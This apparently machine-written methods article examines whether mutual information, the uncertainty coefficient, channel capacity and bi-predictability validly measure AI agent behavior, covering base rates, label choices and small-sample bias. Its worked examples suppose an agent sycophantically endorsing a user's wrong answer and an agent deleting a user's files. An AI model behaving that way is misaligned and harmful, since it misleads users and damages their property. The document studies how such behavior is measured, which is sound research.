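# Construct validity of information-theoretic measures of AI agent behavior

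## The quantities and the question of validity

Information theory is the branch of mathematics for measuring uncertainty and how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Shannon (1948) developed it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* to work out how much information a telegraph or telephone line can carry. Its quantities apply to any variables, and researchers now use them to study AI agents, which are programs that take in observations and act on them. They compute the dependence between variables from records of what agents saw, sent and did, or of activity inside a network, and report it as communication, influence, power or coordination. Whether the results measure those properties is a question of what psychologists call construct validity. A construct is a property that a measurement should capture but that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity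 is the degree to which evidence and argument support interpreting the measurement as a measure of that construct.

### One table, five quantities

Suppose an agent answers factual questions. In half of the trials, the user first states a wrong opinion, and the agent endorses the wrong answer 40% of the time. In the other half, the user states no opinion, and the agent endorses the wrong answer 10% of the time. These percentages are behavior rates, meaning the fraction of trials in a given condition in which the agent shows a given behavior. Of all trials, 20% have a stated opinion and a wrong answer endorsed, 30% have a stated opinion and no wrong answer endorsed, 5% have no stated opinion and a wrong answer endorsed, and 45% have neither.

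| | Agent endorses the wrong answer | Agent does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User states a wrong opinion | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| User states no opinion | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Write X for what the user did and Y for what the agent did, and treat the shares, for now, as true probabilities. The *entropy* of a variable is the average uncertainty about it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

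The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. X is a fair coin, so H(X) is exactly 1 bit. Y is split 25 to 75, which makes it a little easier to guess, so H(Y) is 0.811 bits.

*Mutual information* (MI) is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The last term is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The agent endorses the wrong answer in 40% of the trials with an opinion, which gives an entropy of 0.971 bits, and in 10% of the others, which gives 0.469 bits. The average is 0.720 bits, so MI is 0.811 − 0.720 = 0.091 bits, or 0.063 nats. A fourfold difference in the endorsement rate therefore produces an MI of less than a tenth of a bit. The best single guess in both conditions is that the agent will not endorse the wrong answer, but MI is still positive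 because that guess is more likely to be right in the trials without an opinion.

Dividing MI by the entropy of the variable one wants to predict gives the *uncertainty coefficient*, or Theil's U:

U(Y|X) = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Learning what the user did removes about 11.3% (0.091/0.811) of the uncertainty about the agent. Learning what the agent did removes 9.1% of the uncertainty about the user, because the divisor is now H(X). The two percentages are close here only because the two entropies are close.

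*Conditional mutual information* brings in a third variable Z. One computes the MI of X and Y separately for each value of Z and averages:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(z) I(X;Y|Z=z)

Let Z be the difficulty of the question. Suppose the trials were not randomized and users voiced wrong opinions mostly on hard questions, with 80% of the trials with an opinion being hard, against 20% of the others. Suppose too that the agent ignores the user completely and endorses the wrong answer on half of the hard questions and none of the easy ones. It then endorses the wrong answer in 40% of the trials with an opinion and 10% of the others. This gives the same table as before, so MI is again 0.091 bits, but conditional on difficulty it is zero. Conditioning can also raise the value. Suppose instead that the trials were randomized, half of the questions were hard, and the rates with and without an opinion were 70% and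 20% on hard questions and 10% and 0% on easy ones. The table would again be the same, but the conditional MI would be 0.122 bits.

The last of the five, *channel capacity*, is the largest MI that any distribution of inputs can produce:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Here the agent is the channel and the user's opinion is the input. With the two behavior rates held fixed, MI peaks at 0.092 bits, the channel's capacity, when the user states an opinion in about 46% of trials. The half-and-half design was nearly optimal by chance, since MI depends on the design and can fall well below capacity. Shannon distinguished capacity from the information actually sent using a simpler example, a noiseless teletype line. Its 32 symbols of equal length give a capacity of five bits per symbol, but whether the line reaches that rate depends on the source.

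### What mutual information guarantees, and what it leaves open

MI is attractive because it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. An ordinary correlation can be zero even when the variables depend on each other in a curved or irregular way. In the running example, any difference between the two behavior rates makes the true MI positive.

MI is also symmetric, and it cannot exceed the smaller of the two variables' entropies. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) reports an example from repeated games, in which MI between observation and action was indistinguishable from zero in agents evolved in simulation. Those agents had settled on free-riding and took nearly the same action in every round. Their actions had an entropy of 0.030 bits, so MI between their actions and any other variable could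 not have exceeded 0.030 bits. The paper recommends reporting the entropies next to the MI for this reason.

Processing Y alone cannot increase its MI with X. Suppose an automated grader labels the agent's answers and gets one in ten wrong at random. The recorded rates become 42% and 18%, and MI drops from 0.091 to 0.051 bits. This guarantee no longer holds if the grader also has access to what the user said, because its labels may then depend on X other than through the agent.

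These guarantees leave out much of what a reader will want to know. An agent might endorse the wrong answer in 10% of the trials with a wrong opinion and in 40% of those without, perhaps because a user's mistake prompts it to check its facts. Its MI is 0.091 bits, the same as that of a very bad agent with rates of 60% and 90%. Swapping the rows or the columns of the table doesn't change the MI, so one cannot tell from it which way the behavior moved, let alone whether the change was good. MI is also symmetric in the two variables, so it doesn't indicate which one acted on the other, and in the version of the case with hard and easy questions, perhaps neither did.

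Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory because he considered it irrelevant to the engineering problem. What mattered was that the actual message is selected from a set of possible messages. *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* explains that a meaningful message and pure nonsense can therefore be equivalent in information. Weaver added that the engineering aspects of communication may still bear on the semantic ones. This seems right, since a signal that is independent of everything around it is a poor candidate for a message. Dependence is then something like a weak precondition for communication in the everyday sense.

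As his theory spread to other fields, Shannon warned in a 1956 note, "The Bandwagon", that it "has perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" (quoted in Noll's *Claude E. Shannon*). He also thought it was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics and the other social sciences. His warning does not rule out using the theory's quantities in a new field, but it implies that anyone who does so needs an argument that they mean there what their names suggest.

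### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account of such an argument in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Sometimes a tester can check a test against an accepted criterion. An employer, for example, cares how well people do the job, so a test with blocks is useful if it predicts job performance. Sometimes the test is simply a sample of what the tester cares about, such as spelling. Anxiety and hostility have neither an agreed criterion nor an agreed set of items, so the tester has to show which underlying attribute accounts for the scores.

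Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, there are rival interpretations to consider, such as that X measures academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with vocational aims or social class, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of laws that ties a construct to other constructs and to observations a *nomological network*. A construct has only the content its network gives it, so two people who use the same word with different networks in mind will draw opposite conclusions from the same data. This applies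 when one person uses "influence" to mean any predictive dependence and another uses it to mean a causal effect.

Validity therefore belongs to interpretations. As Cronbach and Meehl put it, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The 0.091 bits of the running case support the inference that the agent's answers were associated with the user's stated opinion in these trials. They give far less support to the inference that the agent is sycophantic, meaning disposed to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. A significance test is not enough to establish the second inference. Cronbach and Meehl remark that after rejecting the null hypothesis, one must still state the degree of validity. Usually this degree can only be bounded. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes such knowledge, then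 at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity.

The evidence comes in several kinds, which can be illustrated with sycophancy. *Content* evidence concerns whether a test covers the whole construct. Users can pressure an agent by stating an opinion, objecting repeatedly, or claiming expertise, so a test that uses only stated opinions covers only part of sycophancy. *Predictive* evidence concerns behavior outside the test, where agents with high scores should give in to users more often.

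*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the concepts of *convergent* and *discriminant* evidence. A measure should agree with other measures of the same construct that use different methods, and agree less with measures of different constructs. High correlations with measures of other constructs can therefore invalidate a test. Their classic example is a social intelligence test from the 1930s. Its subtests for memory, comprehension and vocabulary correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and correlated more strongly with the subtests of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so there was no sign of a separate trait of social intelligence. Campbell and Fiske also stressed that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. This matters here because MI and the uncertainty coefficient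 will nearly always rise and fall together when computed from the same table, but their agreement is not convergent evidence, since both use the same counts.

Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was poor. If agents with high MI stand firm in real conversations, the table may have measured something like ignorance of hard questions, or sycophancy may be several dispositions with one name. The failed prediction alone does not show which explanation is correct, and a researcher who changes the theory in response needs new data to test the revised version.

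*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to evaluations of language models in a review of 445 benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as a chain from a phenomenon to a task, then to a metric, and finally to a claim. Only 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The evidence was sometimes no more than a suggestion from the benchmark's designers that it captured users' intentions better.

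*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations among 56 benchmarks across 53 models. The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias, using questions about ambiguous situations where the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model can get these wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The paper also found method effects of the kind Campbell and Fiske described. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge predicted the similarity of their rankings better than whether they addressed the same concept. Some benchmarks did fit their labels, including one for over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), which correlated more strongly with others for the same concept than with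 benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

Correlations of this kind need careful interpretation because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard factor models, which explain many scores in terms of a few hidden abilities, often recover a proxy for model size. Two measures of "coordination" might therefore correlate only because both increase with model size.

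### Three ways a measure can fail

An objection to a published number can target different parts of the measurement process. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, summarizes a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that separates the background concept (all the things people mean by a word), the systematized concept (the one meaning a researcher settles on), the instrument, and the measurements it yields. Information-theoretic measures have three kinds of validity problems.

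*Estimation error* means that the right quantity has been estimated inaccurately. For example, if an agent endorses the wrong answer in 25% of trials whatever the user says, the true MI is zero. But with 20 trials in each condition, the agent could easily endorse the wrong answer seven times in one condition and three times in the other, and putting those frequencies into the formula gives 0.039 bits. Small samples usually push the estimate upward like this, and the problem is worse when the variables have many dimensions.

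In a *wrong quantity* error, the computation is sound, but the result is not the quantity the report names. For example, nats may be labeled as bits, a value may be divided by the wrong entropy, or plain MI may be given where the claim concerns MI conditional on difficulty. Papadopoulos and Psannis highlight a less obvious case. Neural networks are often trained on lower bounds on MI, and one of the most common, InfoNCE, cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch. Such a bound may work well for training, but a low value does not establish that MI is low.

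The *wrong construct* is the hardest error to notice because the calculation itself is correct. The agent that ignored its user and struggled with hard questions had an MI of 0.091 bits. That value was correctly computed and named, but it would be false to call it the user's influence. More trials would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Agreement among judges doesn't correct it either. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that raters who all score the same distorted material can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing.

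Sometimes a mathematical analysis is enough to show that a measure has been misinterpreted. Cronbach and Meehl describe tests that scored "empathy" by how well a judge predicted another person's answers to a questionnaire. Analysis of the scoring showed that the result depended on several of the judge's general habits in perceiving other people, so a high score was no evidence that the judge had understood the particular person.

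## What a value computed from behavior rates depends on

The agent's MI of 0.091 bits in the sycophancy example is only partly a property of the agent. Even if the experimenter knew, with no sampling error, that the behavior rate was 40% with the cue (the user's wrong opinion) and 10% without it, MI and U would still depend on how often the cue appears, how common the behavior is overall, and which tasks and labels go into the table.

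### How often the cue appears

The experimenter chose to present the cue in half of the trials. Other choices give other values for the same agent:

| Share of trials with the cue | MI (bits) | U of the behavior given the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.038 | 6.9% |
| 46% | 0.092 | 11.6% |
| 50% | 0.091 | 11.3% |
| 90% | 0.030 | 3.1% |

When the cue appears in 10% of trials, the agent endorses the wrong answer in 13% of all trials, which gives an entropy of 0.557 bits. Knowing whether the cue is present reduces this to 0.519 bits, so MI is 0.038 bits. MI is low because the cue is usually absent, and its absence barely changes the prediction of the agent's answer. MI reaches capacity when the cue appears in about 46% of trials, but U peaks at 11.9% when the cue appears in about 37%.

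Changing how often the cue appears can reverse which of the two U values is larger. With the cue in half of trials, U is 11.3% for predicting the behavior and 9.1% for predicting the cue. With the cue in 10% of trials, the values are 6.9% and 8.2%. Anyone who inferred the direction of influence from the larger value would reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

The share of trials that carry the cue matters most when comparing agents. A second agent with rates of 35% and 15% is clearly less responsive to the cue than the first. Yet its MI at an even split is 0.039 bits, slightly more than the first agent's when only a tenth of trials carry the cue. This could easily happen when one value comes from an experiment and the other from logs of ordinary use, where nobody controls how often users state wrong opinions. Capacity avoids the problem because it is the maximum MI over all splits,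 but only if the two rates stay the same at every split. They may change if, for example, an agent that meets a wrong opinion in every second message of a long conversation starts to discount such opinions.

### Where the rates lie

If the split stays even and the rates stay 30 percentage points apart, the value still depends on the rates themselves. Rates of 65% and 35% give 0.066 bits, 40% and 10% give 0.091, and 30% and 0% give 0.169. The values differ because the pairs differ in how strongly a wrong endorsement indicates the cue. An observer who knows only the design would put the chance of a cue at 50%. A wrong endorsement raises that to 65% for the first pair of rates, 80% for the second and 100% for the third. This ordering makes sense if the construct is how well one can recognize the cue from the behavior. It is misleading if the construct is the harm the cue does, because in all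 three cases the cue adds 30 wrong answers per hundred trials in which it appears.

MI is zero whenever the cue makes no difference to how often the agent endorses the wrong answer. An agent that endorses the wrong answer in every trial therefore has an MI of zero. There is no uncertainty about its behavior to remove, so U is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A developer who trained an agent to minimize the MI between users' opinions and wrong answers could succeed by making it wrong all the time.

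### Pooled tasks and merged labels

Opposite effects can cancel when one table covers several kinds of task. Suppose the agent has rates of 40% and 10% on history questions but 10% and 40% on arithmetic. The MI is 0.091 bits for each kind of task. If the table pools equal numbers of both, both rates are 25% and the MI is zero.

Pooling can also create dependence. Suppose one model always searches the web and always cites sources, and another never does either. Within each model, neither behavior varies, so the MI between the two behaviors is zero. Pooling the models' data in equal parts gives an MI of one bit. That bit reflects a difference between the models and isn't evidence that searching leads an agent to cite.

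The choice of behavior labels matters as much. Suppose a grader uses three labels. With the cue, the agent endorses the wrong answer in 40% of trials, hedges in 10% and answers correctly in 50%. Without the cue, the rates are 10%, 40% and 50%. MI is 0.139 bits with all three labels. Merging hedging with correct answers gives the original table, where MI is 0.091 bits, while merging hedging with wrong answers gives an MI of zero. Merging labels cannot increase MI, but it can increase U, because it also reduces the entropy in the denominator. Here U rises from 9.3% with three labels to 11.3% with the two labels of the original table.

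Splitting labels carries the opposite risk. Suppose an agent gives the wrong answer in 25% of trials whatever the user does, and a grader records each error as "agrees with the user's mistake" with a cue and "makes a mistake unprompted" without one. MI rises from zero to 0.25 bits, nearly three times the value for the agent that does respond to its user. The entire increase comes from the label definitions, because each error label can occur in only one of the two conditions.

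### Dividing by an entropy

Normalizing is most justified for rare behaviors. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files in 2% of the trials with some cue and never without it. If half the trials have the cue, MI is only 0.010 bits, about a ninth of the value in the running example, while U is 12.5%, slightly above the running example's 11.3%. MI is low mostly because there is little uncertainty about a behavior that rarely occurs, and U corrects for that. U also puts behaviors with two labels and behaviors with five on the same scale from 0 to 1. But U can be large even when the behavior almost never happens, so it should not be used to rank behaviors by how often they cause trouble.

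*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) uses U to check whether different descriptions of an agent's behavior overlap, a question for which normalizing makes sense. The paper profiles agents on everyday tasks along 23 behavioral axes, such as when the agent searches the web or how it handles missing information. A language model reads the record of each run and assigns one label per axis. The overlap analysis compares all 253 pairs of axes, using 3,612 runs by 14 models on 86 tasks.

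Song and colleagues used two measures of association between pairs of axes. The first, Cramér's V, is symmetric and ranges from 0 to 1. By the usual conventions, 53 of the 253 pairs had a medium or large V. The second, U, was calculated in both directions for each pair, and its mean was only 3.40% and its median 1.39%. Song and colleagues inferred that most axes capture different aspects of behavior.

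The two results are closer than they look. The table with rates of 65% and 35% has a V of 0.3, the conventional threshold for a medium association between two-valued variables, and a U of 6.6%. For weak associations, U is roughly proportional to the square of V. With two evenly split labels, a U of 3.4% corresponds to behavior rates of about 61% and 39%, a difference many readers would not call negligible.

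Random labeling errors lower U further. The judge's labels matched the majority of three human annotators in 83.5% of the cases that had a majority, and pairs of humans agreed with each other only 62.6% of the time. If two axes were exact duplicates, each with two equally common labels, U should be 100%. But if the judge got each label wrong independently 16.5% of the time, U would fall to 15%. Under the same assumptions, an observed U of 3.4% corresponds to a true value of about 17.5%. Real axes have more labels than this example, and Song and colleagues took the most frequent of three annotations per run, which removes some of the random error. Errors could also raise U, because the same judge reads the same record for every axis, so misreading one passage can affect two labels at once and make them dependent.

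Rare labels also complicate these values. On the personalization axis, which covers whether the agent uses facts about the user, the judge chose "Tailored" 95.9% of the time on average, so the entropy was only 0.25 to 0.29 bits. Knowing how closely the agent kept to the requested scope removed 32.6% of this uncertainty, while knowing the personalization label removed only 4.5% of the uncertainty about scope. Both percentages are the same MI, somewhat under a tenth of a bit, divided by entropies that differ by a factor of about seven. Even if the scope label had completely determined the personalization label, the second percentage could hardly have exceeded 16%. If the judge's error rate on personalization was close to its average, mistakes could also outnumber the true exceptions to "Tailored". Labels on most axes were spread much more evenly, so this problem does not extend to the whole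 taxonomy.

The strongest association, between the number of web searches and their timing, came partly from how the two were defined. Knowing the number removed 66.7% of the uncertainty about the timing, but a run without any search must be labeled "none" on both axes. Pooling data across models and tasks may have contributed to other associations. Song and colleagues computed V and U from tables that combined all models and tasks, but tested significance by shuffling labels only within the runs of one model on one task. All 15 large associations passed that test, but 11 of the 38 medium ones failed. Differences between models or tasks may have produced those 11, though the test also had little power because there were only three runs per model and task.

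The results still support a weaker conclusion, that most pairs of axes are probably not duplicates. U was below 10% in both directions for 230 of the 253 pairs, and exact duplicates with evenly spread labels should have exceeded 10% even with the assumed noise. A low average U cannot establish the stronger claim that each axis captures a separate aspect of behavior, because several axes together might predict another one quite well.

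Renaming U can hide its dependence on base rates. An online proposal calls it the "coverage ratio" and uses it to grade summaries written by language models. The two variables are whether a source document contains some kind of fact, such as an amount of money, and whether the summary does. The divisor is the entropy of the source variable. Coverage ordinarily means the share of the source's facts that appear in the summary. Suppose a model includes an amount in 90% of its summaries of documents that contain one, and never includes one otherwise. If half of the documents contain an amount, U is 76%. If 95% do, U is 53%, although the model behaves the same way. If all of them do, U is undefined. A model that always mentioned an amount when the source had none, and never when it had one, would score 100%. The ratio can still rank two models on the same documents and the same kind of fact, because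 the divisor is then constant, but a higher rank would mean only that the presence of the fact in the source is more predictable from its presence in the summary.

### A denominator that the numerator cannot reach

U can reach 100% because MI can equal the entropy in its denominator. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, proposed a ratio that lacks this property, called *bi-predictability*. With S for what an agent observes, A for what it does and S′ for what follows, it is

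P = I(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

The numerator cannot exceed either H(S′) or H(S) + H(A). The smaller of two numbers is at most half of their sum, so P is at most 0.5. A system without actions has no H(A) term. P was between 0.47 and 0.48 in simulations of a double pendulum, and averaged 0.33 in 21 trained agents that controlled a simulated running robot. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) interpret the gap as unavoidable for any responsive agent, and propose P as a measure of how well an agent and its environment remain coupled.

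Part of this is mathematically correct. If actions depend on observations, then H(S,A) is smaller than H(S) + H(A), and P cannot quite reach 0.5. But how far P falls below 0.5 depends heavily on how much entropy the actions add to the denominator. If we attach a lamp to the pendulum that displays its state and affects nothing, and record the lamp as the action, the numerator stays the same, the denominator grows by half, and P falls from 0.48 to 0.32, which is within the range for the trained agents. An agent can also have about the same P as the pendulum. If its action is a single bit determined by its observation, and observations and outcomes have 10 bits each and determine each other, P is 10/21, or 0.476. Hafez and colleagues define agency by further conditions, including that the state does not fully determine the action and that the action helps to predict the outcome. The lamp fails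 both, so these conditions, rather than the value of P, distinguish it from an agent.

The categories matter here too. The robot's observations and actions are continuous, so Hafez and colleagues sorted each variable into three bins and computed P over windows of 300 steps. They report that four bins gave unreliable entropies, and left a systematic comparison of bin counts and window lengths to future work. That comparison would be useful because very fine bins push P toward one third for any data. If every step in a window had its own symbol for S, A and S′, all three entropies and the MI would equal log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, and P would be exactly 1/3 even for random numbers.

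Hafez and Nazeri (2026), in *Bi-Predictability*, applied the ratio to conversations between language models, as a measure of "interaction integrity". S is the conversation so far, A is a model's response and S′ is the next prompt. Mean P in undisturbed conversations was 0.275. The numerator is wrong, because MI requires a joint distribution, meaning a record of which prompts follow which responses over many trials. Hafez and Nazeri instead merge the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the texts into one bag and use the entropy of that bag as the joint entropy. For two independent series of fair coin flips, MI is zero, but the merged series is again half heads, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the formula gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, the highest possible value.

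In a long conversation, this version of P depends very little on whether the next prompt fits the context. Suppose the context has an entropy of 8.5 bits with or without the response, the response alone has 6 bits, and the next prompt has 5.4 bits and makes up 2% of all tokens. The 3.1-bit difference between context and prompt matches the average that Hafez and Nazeri report. Adding such a short prompt barely changes the entropy of the merged bag, so P lies between 0.267 and 0.274 whether the prompt shares all of its tokens with the context or none. But a prompt with less varied wording would lower P considerably.

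The main evidence for the measure is that P shifted significantly in all nine combinations of disturbance and model when the researchers inserted contradictions, changes of topic and irrelevant remarks into the conversations. Contradictions lowered it by 29% to 36%. The insertions were all about the same length, but their variety of tokens could still have differed from that of ordinary prompts, so P may have detected unusual wording. Two existing methods, a comparison of sentence embeddings and ratings by a language model, also detected all nine, so P's advantage was that it required little computation.

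Hafez and Nazeri also found that P correlated significantly with embedding similarity in 85% of 34 test conditions and with the ratings in 44%. They concluded that P tracks the structure of a conversation and not its quality. The percentages do not show how strong the correlations were. The label "structural" is also doubtful, because Hafez and colleagues describe the same embedding comparison as a measure of semantic similarity.

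For the robot agents, P has better support as an alarm. *The Informational Cost of Agency* reports that monitoring P and three related quantities detected 89.3% of 168 disturbances, such as added sensor noise or stronger gravity. Monitoring P alone detected 73.2%, and monitoring the agents' reward detected 44.0%. A disturbance counted as detected if at least one later window differed from the baseline by more than three standard deviations. Each trial had about 700 such windows, so even normally distributed values would exceed that threshold about twice by chance, and the paper includes no separate test for false alarms. Both rises and falls in P count as detections because the researchers consider either a sign of trouble, so even by their account a higher P does not mean better integrity.

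A later version of the work by Hafez and Nazeri uses a ratio that is easier to interpret, I(A;S′|S) / H(S′|S). This conditional form of U is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome, given the state, that the action removes, and it can reach 1. When H(S′|S) is 0.05 bits or less, they treat the ratio as unmeasurable rather than low, so they don't mistake a lack of variation in the outcome for a lack of dependence on the action.

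### Reporting the rates

Behavior rates of 40% and 10% are enough to calculate MI and U for any mix of trials, as well as the capacity. But a reader who knows only MI, U and the share of trials with the cue cannot tell this agent from one with rates of 10% and 40%, or of 60% and 90%.

Rates also make the direction and size of a change easy to see. When Song and colleagues instructed one model to decorate its answers with symbols, the share of annotations that recorded extensive decoration rose from 16.5% to 98.4%. If the annotations were split evenly between the two conditions, the MI would be 0.60 bits, which doesn't show the direction of the change. Their behavioral profiles are also collections of rates, and they were stable across tasks. About 90% of the time, a profile built from half of the tasks was closest to the same model's profile on the other half.

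However, 23 axes with up to five labels each produce too many tables to inspect them all. A normalized measure helps find the few worth inspecting. For example, it drew attention to the two web search axes, whose label definitions explained much of the association.

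## Errors from small samples and from high-dimensional data

The calculations so far took the true behavior rates as given. Researchers only have counts from a limited number of trials, and most researchers put the observed frequencies into the formula for MI as if they were the true probabilities. This method is called the *plug-in estimator*, and its upward error in small samples can be larger than the true MI.

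### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

The earlier agent, which shows the behavior 25% of the time whatever the user says, has a true MI of zero. If an experimenter runs ten trials with the cue and ten without, the estimate is zero only if the agent shows the behavior equally often in both conditions. A difference in either direction makes the estimate positive. Since estimates are never negative, the errors can't cancel out over repeated experiments. The average estimate is 0.043 bits, almost half of the 0.091 bits in the running example.

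Ince, Schultz and Panzeri explain the same effect through entropies in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015). Chance makes the observed frequencies more uneven than the true probabilities, so the plug-in entropy is too low on average. In the difference H(Y) − H(Y|X), the second term is underestimated more because each of its entropies is estimated from the trials of a single condition, so the resulting MI is too high on average.

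The size of the error follows from an expansion that Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, uses. Write p for the true probabilities of a variable with K categories and p̂ for the observed frequencies. The plug-in entropy, in nats, is

Ĥ = H + Σ (p − p̂) ln p − D(p̂‖p)

The middle term averages to zero because each observed frequency equals the true probability on average. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. In large samples, D is close to ½ Σ (p̂ − p)²/p. Over N independent trials, the average of (p̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/N, so the sum averages (K − 1)/N. The plug-in entropy is therefore too low by about (K − 1)/(2N) nats on average.

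MI equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). If X has Kx categories and Y has Ky, the pair has KxKy, and the three errors combine to

bias ≈ [(KxKy − 1) − (Kx − 1) − (Ky − 1)] / (2N) = (Kx − 1)(Ky − 1) / (2N) nats

Dividing by ln 2 gives (Kx − 1)(Ky − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. For a table with two rows, two columns and 20 trials, the formula gives a bias of about 0.036 bits, slightly less than the exact 0.043. For ten messages, ten actions and 100 trials, it gives 0.58 bits even when messages and actions are independent. The exact average is 0.69 bits if all messages and actions are equally likely. The formula is less accurate here because it holds only when every possible combination occurs many times, and this table averages only one trial per cell.

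For a given number of conditions, the bias therefore depends mostly on the number of trials per condition relative to the number of possible behaviors. Ince and colleagues simulated eight neurons with 256 possible joint responses, and the plug-in bias became negligible only at about 8,000 trials per stimulus, or 32 for each possible response. They also warn that a finer description of the same responses has a larger bias, so it can look more informative when it isn't. A researcher who codes the exact order of an agent's tool calls will tend to find more MI than one who codes only their number, even if the order carries no extra information.

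*Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) points out that a sample can be large enough to estimate H(X) and H(Y) but far too small to estimate H(X,Y). Checking each variable separately therefore does not reveal the problem. In the paper's simulation, 2,500 samples of variables with 100 to 200 categories produced plug-in estimates far from the true MI of about 0.4 nats.

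### The link to a significance test

The G-test is a standard test of whether two categorical variables are independent. Its statistic is simply MI in another unit:

G = 2N × MI (in nats)

If the variables are independent, G approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (Kx − 1)(Ky − 1) degrees of freedom. Its mean equals its degrees of freedom, and dividing this mean by 2N gives the bias formula again.

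In a two-by-two table, G must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. With 20 trials, this corresponds to an MI of 0.14 bits. In the running example, the agent endorses the wrong answer in four of ten trials with the cue and one of ten without. The estimated MI is 0.091 bits, which is not significant (p = 0.11). A researcher who reports only significant values would omit this result, even though the agent endorsed the wrong answer four times as often with the cue. If the true rates are 40% and 10%, an experiment with 20 trials reaches significance only 44% of the time. About 64 trials would raise this to 80%.

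Very large samples have the reverse problem, because even tiny differences can be statistically significant. With 100,000 trials, an estimate of 0.00003 bits is significant, and a difference between behavior rates of 25.3% and 24.7% can produce that estimate.

The chi-square approximation is also inaccurate in sparse tables. With ten trials in each of two conditions and a true rate of 25% in both, G exceeds 3.84 in 8.5% of experiments instead of 5%. With ten messages, ten actions and 100 trials, G averages about 95 instead of 81 when messages and actions are independent, so the test would produce far too many false positives.

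### The bias in U and in capacity

The bias in U's numerator also biases U. For an agent that ignores the cue, estimating U from 20 trials inflates it by about 0.036/0.811, or 4.4 percentage points. The plug-in entropy in the denominator is too low, which raises U a little further.

The error in U is much larger for rare behaviors. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files once in 200 trials, half of them with the cue. Whichever condition the deletion falls in, the estimated MI is 0.005 bits and U is 11%, close to the 12.5% for the agent that truly deletes files only when it sees the cue. With 20 trials, a single deletion gives a U of 18%.

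Capacity estimates can be even more biased than MI estimates, because maximizing over input distributions gives the most weight to the inputs whose observed behavior happens to differ most. Suppose an experimenter tries ten kinds of cue, with ten trials each, on an agent whose behavior rate is 25% for all of them. The true capacity is zero. With all cues equally frequent, the bias formula gives an estimated MI of 0.065 bits. But the lowest and highest observed rates will typically be about 10% and 50%, and a channel with those two rates has a capacity of 0.148 bits, more than twice as much.

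### Corrections and where they fail

Subtracting the bias is the obvious remedy, but the formula assumes that every combination of categories can occur. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, give the version for tables in which some combinations are impossible. If M cells have a nonzero probability, the bias is about

(M − Kx − Ky + 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

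When all cells are possible, M equals KxKy and the expression reduces to the earlier formula. When few are possible, the bias can be negative. Nobody knows M in advance, and the main corrections differ in how they handle this.

Two cases with ten equally likely messages, ten actions and 100 trials illustrate the differences. In one, the receiver ignores the messages, and the true MI is zero. In the other, each message always produces its own action, and the true MI is 3.32 bits. The average estimates, in bits, are as follows:

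| Method | Messages ignored (true MI 0) | One action per message (true MI 3.32) |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.69 | 3.26 |
| Subtract the bias formula for a full table | 0.10 | 2.67 |
| Miller–Madow | 0.37 | 3.32 |
| Subtract the average after shuffling | 0.00 | 2.57 |
| Jeffreys pseudo-counts | 0.25 | 1.47 |

The Miller–Madow correction takes M to be the number of cells with at least one observation. This works perfectly for the one-to-one receiver, which fills only ten cells. But when the receiver ignores the messages, 100 trials fill only about 63 of the 100 possible cells, so the correction removes less than half of the bias. Panzeri and Treves instead estimate M with a Bayesian procedure that finds the number of possible cells that best explains the number of occupied ones. Even the correct value of 100 would leave 0.10 bits of bias in this case, because the formula omits higher-order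 terms.

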